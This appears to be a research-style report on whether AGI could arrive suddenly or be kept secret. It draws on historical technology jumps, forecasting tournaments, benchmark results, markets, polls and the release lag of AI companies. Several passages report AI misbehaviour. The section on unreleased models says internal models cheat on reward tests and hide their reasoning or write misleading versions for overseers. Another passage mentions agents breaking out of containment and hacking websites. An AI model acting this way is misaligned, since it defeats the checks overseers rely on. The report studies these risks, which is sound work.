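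In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, worried that outsiders would erode the agency's technical advantage. Bomgardner concludes that the agency kept doing its job, often with help from academics like Diffie, while the published methods came to protect online shopping and banking. Cocks admits he didn't foresee any of this, because in 1973 hardly anyone but governments used cryptography. If only GCHQ had found the methods, the public might have waited much longer for them.

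GCHQ waited until December 1997, a month after Ellis died, to confirm that it had invented public-key cryptography first. Cocks was about to give a talk on public-key methods and expected awkward questions. Rumours had circulated for years, and in 1982 Diffie had asked Ellis outright how he came to invent the idea, but Ellis wouldn't say. By then the secret had been of no technical use for at least five years.

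The value of a head start depends on whether its owner can use it before others catch up. Ellis and his colleagues at GCHQ had years, but they lacked affordable hardware to put their discovery to use. An AGI developer would already have the computers and could put its system to work on research on the day of its breakthrough.

### How often technologies jump

The atomic bomb and public-key cryptography are good evidence about how secrets get out and who is kept from knowing them, but two famous cases can't show how often technologies advance suddenly, so they tell us little about how likely a sudden AGI breakthrough is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which a team including Grace and Kokotajlo expanded until 2020, examined many more cases to try to find out how often such advances happen.

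The team began by looking for inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. For each one they chose something measurable, such as the length of the longest bridge, and gathered historical records. They then worked out how many years early each new record had come:

size of jump = (new record − last record) / earlier progress per year − years since the last record

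In their example, a measure stands at 600, has been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate. For measures that had grown exponentially, they extended the exponential curve instead of a straight line. They called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier trend, and robust if they judged by eye that it clearly broke with that trend.

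They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps worth ten years or more, 39 of them large. But many of these trends were so noisy or so sparse that a jump meant little. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
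| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
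| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these advances mattered much less than one would expect from the numbers. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years and never filled its holds. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month, and a ship would have been faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words. Penicillin certainly mattered, but it caused no jump in any measure of syphilis that the team checked.

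In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) looked for features the jumps had in common. Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic, where a technology can't set a record until it can make the whole trip. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly about as fast as an ocean liner would travel in 1909, but only for a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got steadily faster each year, but they didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when one could fly the necessary distance and crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

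Someone watching aeroplanes could have predicted that. Grace makes the same point about missiles, which have to go extremely fast to reach another continent at all. A jump in one measure can therefore be predicted from another. If AI has a threshold like this, perhaps the ability to do research without human help, people who track progress towards it will have some warning even if AI's effects on the world arrive all at once.

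Grace also found that jumps were more common in particular features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in how well it did its main job. Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time. She thought this needed further checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

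### One invention, two measurements

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the figure of 7,000 years for the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a further increase of a little over 11 doublings. At the old pace, that increase would have taken about 5,600 years.

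AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate using more exact data, and at over 3,000 years if it assumes that progress was linear. The jump is enormous by any of these methods, so the precise number hardly matters.

Nuclear weapons may not have brought a sudden improvement in cost-effectiveness. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, excluding development, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the atomic figure to $111,000. These comparisons understate the cost of conventional bombing, because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of the bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that, as a way of killing people, atomic bombs were about as cheap as firebombing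 during the war and ten times cheaper by 1950.

In 1945, the atomic bomb suddenly increased how much one aeroplane could destroy, but the change might have looked gradual to someone tracking costs. People could likewise disagree about whether AGI arrived suddenly, depending on whether they look at what the best system can do or at what it costs to run.

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) explains that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are usually thinking of a single pile of nuclear fuel, which goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as more fuel is added. This is an analogy for AI takeoff, so the history of record-breaking explosions has no bearing on it.

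### Applying the rate to AGI

This study gives several figures that could serve as a probability of sudden AGI. On average, each trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any year, or about 1% over a decade. But 14% of all the progress in an average trend came in such jumps, and 32% of trends had at least one. Each figure is a reasonable measure of how common jumps are, and the data don't show which is the right one to use for AGI.

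All of these figures are also too high for technology in general. The team wanted examples of jumps and looked where it expected to find them, and AI Impacts (2019) warns that its cases are "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at a broader set of 50 technologies, of which 12 seemed to have had big jumps. Its author guessed that a third of those 12 would hold up under closer study, which would be four in 50, or 8%, and suspected that even this was too high.

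Grace came away thinking that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. Only two of the trends concerned AI: the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of programs that label images. Neither had a jump of even ten years. But this is a small sample, and the study is too old to include any recent jumps in AI measures.

A jump to AGI would be hard to measure in years of skipped progress, because nobody has a long record of how close machines are to matching the best humans at everything. That calculation is possible for bridges because people have measured them for centuries.

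Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress causes a further problem. Explosives took 500 years to double in power, so even a modest improvement could count as centuries of progress. If some measure of AI doubled every year, it would have to rise about a thousandfold at once to count as a ten-year jump, and a sudden doubling would be too small to include. Yet a company that privately gained a year on everyone else could have all the lead it needed.

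## What forecasters, markets and the public expected

The history of other technologies gives only a rough idea of how likely a jump to AGI is. Another way to judge whether AGI would catch people off guard is to look at how well they have predicted AI so far. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the organisers compared the forecasts with them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

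Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

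The same advances in language models produced all four outcomes, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. If they had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' figures, and about one in 500 based on the experts'.

Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. For 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which may partly explain their better record on AI. Across all the questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

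Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumes nothing will change. The rule does well because many of the things people ask about change slowly or never happen. Someone whose years of answering questions about wars and treaties have taught them to expect little change may well recognize rapid change in AI too late. However, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions, crowd forecasts mostly matched how often events happened. They were less accurate in some highly consequential areas, where the errors tended to go in one direction.

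The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the domain experts gave 9%, though only five of those experts answered. This question is still open. The experts did better on the AI questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks, so the results don't show whose long-range forecasts to believe.

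### Two benchmarks that filled up quickly

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems in a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar environments that people can solve. At its launch in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. The gap shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model, but even the lower score would have seemed remarkable in March.

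Either score looks like a sudden jump on a chart, but steady improvement can produce such a jump. Suppose the odds that an AI solves a typical problem double every month and a half. An AI that starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, reaches 46% after six months, 93% after a year and 97% two months after that. A score of 5% therefore doesn't show that a test will stay unsolved for a decade.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) admits he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

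Experts made a similar error about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert surveyed from November to December 2025 expected AI to score 14% in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. By Todd's account, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

AI's progress in research mathematics surprised people even more. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it, and recalls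 that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls sceptics saying that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, or when AI solved a Millennium problem. Both have now happened, and Aaronson complains that many of the same people have named a new test. Yudkowsky predicted this shift in his fire alarm essay.

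### Forecasts that came too early

Some forecasts have instead overestimated how fast AI would progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only the one about gold at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Geoffrey Hinton had suggested that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that it would write 90% of code in 2025, and Elon Musk that it would become smarter than any human that year. None of this happened. Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, which the site also counts as a miss.

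The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so a success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd has a more favorable view of predictions by the heads of AI companies. He thinks anyone who heard them predict something within six months, and assumed it would take six to 18 months, would have done pretty well.

The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same authors, estimates that reality has moved about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

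A group of 421 forecasters, most of whom had heard of the survey through posts on X or a newsletter about AI, made errors of both kinds. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
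| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These people followed AI closely, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their benchmark forecasts were mostly right, but those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. A person can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about AGI, because benchmarks leave so much out. Most benchmarks use tidy tasks with quick feedback, for example, while AI research involves huge bodies of code and many jobs at once.

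That also helps explain why Hinton was wrong about radiologists while Todd was too cautious about mathematics. AI has tended to pass tests sooner than people expected and replace workers later. Revenue is a partial exception, since customers have been paying for AI much sooner than even enthusiasts predicted. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP or employment by now.

### The expert panel

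The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, a project that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced. Between April and July 2026, the institute asked about AGI, risks and benefits. Some of the median answers, together with the share of each group who were optimistic, were:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
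|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year it will do so for eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The first forecast was nearly out of date before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the longest such task at 1.5 hours on 20 April. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

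The harm figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and refer to an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. Members of the public thought such an event about half as likely as the experts did, although they were more pessimistic about AI's effects overall.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 if it comes this century. Including the chance that it doesn't, their probability is about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so it would pass 50% in the late 2050s.

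Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is a good reason to take early AGI dates seriously but a poor basis for choosing a particular one. Todd expected AI to take more than five years to reach 97% on FrontierMath, and it nearly got there in about one. If the experts' AGI forecasts were wrong by the same factor, AGI would arrive around 2031. But nobody has shown that errors about mathematics tests carry over to AGI, and predictions that AI would replace workers have mostly been too early.

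### What the wording can hide

The panel's question defines AGI differently from this report. It sets a lower standard for ability, because the system only has to beat 90% of professionals, rather than equal the best, on 90% of the desk tasks in each job. But the system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, so AGI that a company kept for its own research for a year would not count during that year. The date also depends on when over half the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could take a while if experts argue about definitions. The median of 2050 is therefore a forecast of public, affordable and widely recognised AGI. The surprise that Kokotajlo worries about could happen well before then.

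A footnote in the write-up adds to the confusion by apparently defining the same AGI question by top human performance. This standard is much closer to the strict definition, so a forecaster using it would presumably choose a later year.

Another question described three levels of progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s ...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the level labelled "slow" was AGI or close to it. That may go too far, since the institute has described that level as AI that is only a capable assistant to human workers. But if the slowest option already includes a lot of progress, forecasters who expect less have no option that matches their view, and the results will make the panel look more confident than it is.

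The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each level of progress when 2030 came. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance of rapid progress. But someone who was certain of moderate progress and thought 23% of their colleagues would call it rapid would have given the same answer. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected the text after critics pointed this out.

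Small differences in wording may also explain why two surveys about Millennium problems disagreed so much. The AI researchers' median date was 2054, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported a 60% chance by 2040. The panel's question also counted cases where AI only helped, and the institute asked it some months later, after more progress.

### Experts who changed their minds

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who have published dates for AGI more than once. In 2023 and 2024, they mostly moved their dates earlier. In 2025, everyone who changed their date moved it later, except Todd. From January to April 2026, every change was to an earlier date.

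A good forecaster's next revision should be as likely to move the date earlier as later, so a whole group revising in the same direction suggests that people are reacting to the latest models. If AI companies stopped releasing their best models, outsiders would think progress had slowed and predict later dates for AGI just as it was getting closer.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his forecast mainly because of AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and some AI research.

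Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn made it less useful at work. Patel still held that view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), and still thought it naive to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. But Patel now thought that AI research could speed up even while most offices carried on as before. If Patel is right, people who judge AI by their own jobs will be among the last to notice the speedup.

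Others gave later dates the same month. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the same chance at over 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. The two didn't consider this a huge difference, and agreed that society needs a plan in either case. They seem right, since few people would ignore a 20% chance of something this large within about two years.

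Paul Christiano was more worried than Erdil. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. These people are not a random sample of experts, and podcasts tend to invite guests with striking views. The expert panel's median of 2050 dates from the spring, before the mathematics results that changed Patel's mind, so it may have changed since.

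Forecasters have even misjudged how soon AI would rival them at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10–15 years to match the top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by the time of *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thought it was close. In a contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to be meaningful, though people still took the top four individual places. Cowen's estimate now looks much closer than Silver's. If AI companies keep better forecasting systems for themselves, they may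 soon make better predictions than outsiders, including about AI.

### Interest rates and share prices

Investors have a stronger reason than survey respondents to predict AGI's arrival correctly, because they lose money if they're wrong. If they expected AGI soon, interest rates should be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and businesses would want to borrow to build chip factories and power stations. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that people who expect AI to kill them would also push rates up, because they would rather spend their money than save it. The paper treats interest rates and asset prices as evidence that investors thought transformative AGI by 2043 was improbable.

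A standard textbook model shows how large the effect might be. With a common assumption about how much people value extra money as they get richer, the interest rate after inflation is

interest rate = impatience + expected growth

Impatience is the return people want just for waiting. If it is 1% a year and people are sure that spending will grow by 2% a year, the interest rate is 3%. If they are sure of 10% growth a year for the next decade, the interest rate is 11%.

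Few investors would be sure, however. If they think there is a 20% chance of 10% growth and an 80% chance of 2%, the ten-year rate in this model is only about 4.2%. With even odds it is about 6.2%. The prospect of AGI raises the rate less than its probability would suggest because investors value a bond's payout most in the future where they are poorer, which is the one without AGI. The increase of 1.2 percentage points in the 20% case could easily have some other cause, such as heavy government borrowing. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth almost certain, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 20% chance.

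Investors might also expect AGI without expecting explosive growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts forecast growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. Their median forecast was 5%, compared with about 2% recently, and they gave a one in ten chance of at least 10%. The bond market would react far less if investors shared these forecasts than if they expected output to multiply within a few years.

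*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives a reason to expect a stronger signal from interest rates. In its model, people's wealth determines how much automated labour they will control once transformative AI arrives. Everyone therefore tries to get richer than everyone else beforehand, which drives up interest rates without changing anyone's share. Rates could rise well before any breakthrough. However, the model assumes that people agree about how likely transformative AI is to arrive, and they clearly don't.

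High interest rates can also be a misleading sign that markets expect AGI. Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) discusses whether over $10 trillion of spending on AI by the end of the decade could raise interest rates and bankrupt some countries. Lenders would be charging more because AI companies wanted so much money, and they would only have to believe that the companies could repay them, not that AGI was coming.

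Share prices are also an ambiguous sign of whether investors expect AGI. Investors who expected it should put a high value on companies that own chips or supply what AI needs, and a low value on companies that AI could replace. But investors who simply expected AI software to sell well would also buy chipmakers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some members of the expert panel saw the high valuations of AI companies as a bubble, while others saw them as a sign of future revenue. Prices also depend on how many shares are for sale. For years American companies supported prices by buying back their own shares, but Reuters' *Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks* (2026) reports that very large AI listings are now adding to the supply. Prices could fall for that reason even if nobody's view of AGI had changed.

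Markets would be least useful if a company built AGI in secret, because prices reflect what investors in general believe, and most investors wouldn't know. The few dozen employees who did know couldn't move the government bond market with their own savings, and betting heavily on particular shares might break the law or reveal the secret.

### Worried but not prepared

Most Americans already see AI as a cause for concern. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The majority included both Republicans and Democrats. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

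These answers are very weak evidence of whether anyone is ready for AGI. People can easily tell a pollster they are concerned about a danger that seems fifty years away. "Somewhat concerned" could describe someone who often worries about AI or someone who had never thought about it before the poll. People who say AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs, fake videos or electricity bills. The public sample in the expert panel was less positive about AI than the experts and also expected it to improve more slowly, so people with those views could be worried about AI and still be surprised by a sudden breakthrough.

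Asking people which problem they put first reveals more than asking whether they are concerned. By the end of 2025, only about 0.6% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, according to the figures Epoch AI used. The share may have risen since, but it would have to rise enormously to match the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned. The forecasters had expected 2%, and some gave figures above 5%. Most of them think about AI a great deal, and they overestimated how much the rest of the country shared their priorities.

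Pollsters could measure preparation by asking people whether they have changed their savings, training or vote because of AI, and asking officials what they would do in the first week after a company announced AGI. Public worry would probably make it easier for a government to act quickly in that week, but the government would still need a plan.

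## How long new capabilities stay inside AI companies

Forecasters, investors and voters mostly judge AI by the models they can use, and the companies that make those models usually have better ones. The release lag is the time between when a company first has a capability and when outsiders learn of it. If the lag is a few weeks, outsiders see almost what the companies see, but after a year they may be arguing about a system that the company replaced long ago.

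### The dates on record

Companies seldom publish the dates that anyone would need to measure a lag, so the record is thin:

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finishes training, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic trains it, early 2024 | Public release, June 2024 (revised version, October 2024) | 2–5 months (6–9 for the revision) |
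| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff start using an early version, 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Outside testers get access | Release | At least 10 business days |

The last column doesn't show that lags are shrinking, because the rows measure different periods. The GPT-4 row runs from the end of training to public release. The Claude Mythos Preview row starts on the day staff could first use an early version, a date given in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) that may fall before the end of training. It ends at the announcement, when outsiders learned what the model could do. Anthropic let only selected organisations use the model, for cyber defence, so a lag measured to general release would not yet have ended on 7 April.

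The Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates are less precise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained the model nine to 12 months earlier. Two versions had that name and he didn't make clear which he meant, so there are two ranges. The figure for Claude Mythos 5.1 is a minimum. The evaluation group METR (2026) tested the model for 10 business days before release, and Anthropic supplied results from 212 benchmarks, so Anthropic's staff had probably had the model for longer.

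A company that wants AI to speed up its own research can start benefiting when it first uses a model internally, so that date matters most to it. The announcement date matters more to outsiders, who can't respond to a model they haven't heard of.

In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed at a lag of three to nine months. GPT-4 falls within that range and Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably does, but the lag for Claude Mythos Preview was about half the three-month minimum. His guess could still be right about the models that worry him most, because the table can include only models that a company chose to announce and date. It would miss a model that a company had kept to itself for two years.

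### What the same lag hides now

The faster AI improves, the more progress a given lag hides. One measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

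Suppose that a company's best internal model today is the one its customers will get when the lag is over. Then

internal time horizon / public time horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

| Lag | If horizons double every 7 months | If they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 1.1 times as long | 1.3 times as long |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |

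A company that kept a constant seven-month lag would have increased its lead over its customers from twofold to nearly fourfold without becoming more secretive.

The change looks larger in hours. In March 2025 the best public models could manage tasks of about an hour, so a model seven months ahead would have managed about two. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach up to 27 hours. A model seven months ahead would reach about 104, or more than two and a half weeks of full-time work. The lead that outsiders couldn't see would have grown from about one hour to 77.

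Capabilities improve in jumps as new models arrive, so the gap at any moment can be far from what the formula gives. According to figures in the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 could complete four-minute ones. When ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, astonished the public in November 2022, OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 three months earlier and so already had a model that would handle tasks eight times as long. More recently, Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the record that GPT-5.2 had set two months before, so someone who missed that one release would have been wrong about the record by a factor of two.

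Outsiders can also underestimate what a company does with a model that is already public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's remark that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. That number is surely offhand, but a company that can run thousands of copies on one problem will get results that a customer with a subscription can't.

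### Reasons to keep a model in house

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) considers the economics of internal deployment, in which only the organisation that developed a system can use it. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. Once a system can do their work, the company may gain more by using it to build the next system than by renting it out. The company furthest ahead would then improve fastest, extending its lead.

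Companies also have a strategic reason to release less, because rivals learn from the systems they release. Stix and colleagues expect companies to cut back on releases for competitive advantage as they get closer to AGI, and think some systems may only ever be used inside the company that built them.

The main reason against holding back, as with a secret takeoff, is the sales a company would lose.

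Chips are scarce, and a chip that is answering customers' questions can't also run research experiments. A company should keep the chip for research when an hour of research adds more to its future profits than customers would pay for that hour. In 2022 a language model was of little help to the people building the next one, so selling access was the obvious choice. The case for selling weakens as AI gets better at research.

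Using a powerful model internally also has risks. In 2025, Stix and colleagues knew of no public evidence on how carefully companies vetted internal systems. The Mythos Preview document provides a little evidence about Anthropic, which held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely because it feared that the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic's earlier models had gone into internal use without such a review. The company also admits that it discovered some problems in its safety processes only after it had begun using the model.

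### Models that staff would rather not release

AI companies may now be holding back some models because they can't control them. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believed the companies could do this. None of the models yet surpassed people in virtually every field, but recent advances had shocked the companies' researchers.

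The sources described two technical problems. The first is that companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it.

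Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

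Anthropic's reply seems right to me about safety. A model that can deceive its overseers is dangerous to a company that uses it for research, whether or not the company sells it. But keeping models internal would make outsiders think progress had slowed. The calculation above, which assumes the public eventually gets each model, would then understate the gap.

The story is limited evidence because its sources are anonymous, alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. One of the few public measurements suggests a smaller gap. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of LessWrong comments, dprkay (2026) looked at a graph METR had published of Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones. Two of the unreleased models appeared to be versions of models the public already had. They scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public versions on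 an index that was rising by 29 points a year, a gap of about three weeks of progress.

Both accounts could be accurate. The graph shows benchmark performance for models up to the autumn, while the staff were talking in late November about models they had seen at work. Two small gaps also don't show that every unreleased model is only slightly better.

### A proof from a model nobody could buy

Outsiders did get one demonstration of what Anthropic had in November 2026, when one of its mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. That function is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed.

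Anthropic had given a hint three months earlier, on 10 August, in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). A staff member had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic reported that two of its mathematicians checked the argument and that Claude also wrote a proof that a computer could check.

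Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before. This was a reasonable comment on the mathematics, because showing that two-thirds of the zeros lie on the line doesn't show how to deal with the rest. But it was a poor guide to what the company's models would do next. A reader interested in hidden models would have done better to ask how capable a system must be to improve, almost in passing, a bound that had taken people decades of work.

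A published result shows the minimum an unreleased model can do and the latest date by which it could do it. Mathematical results are unusually good evidence because anyone with the training can check a proof without access to the model that produced it, whereas a company could exaggerate a benchmark score or pick a flattering test.

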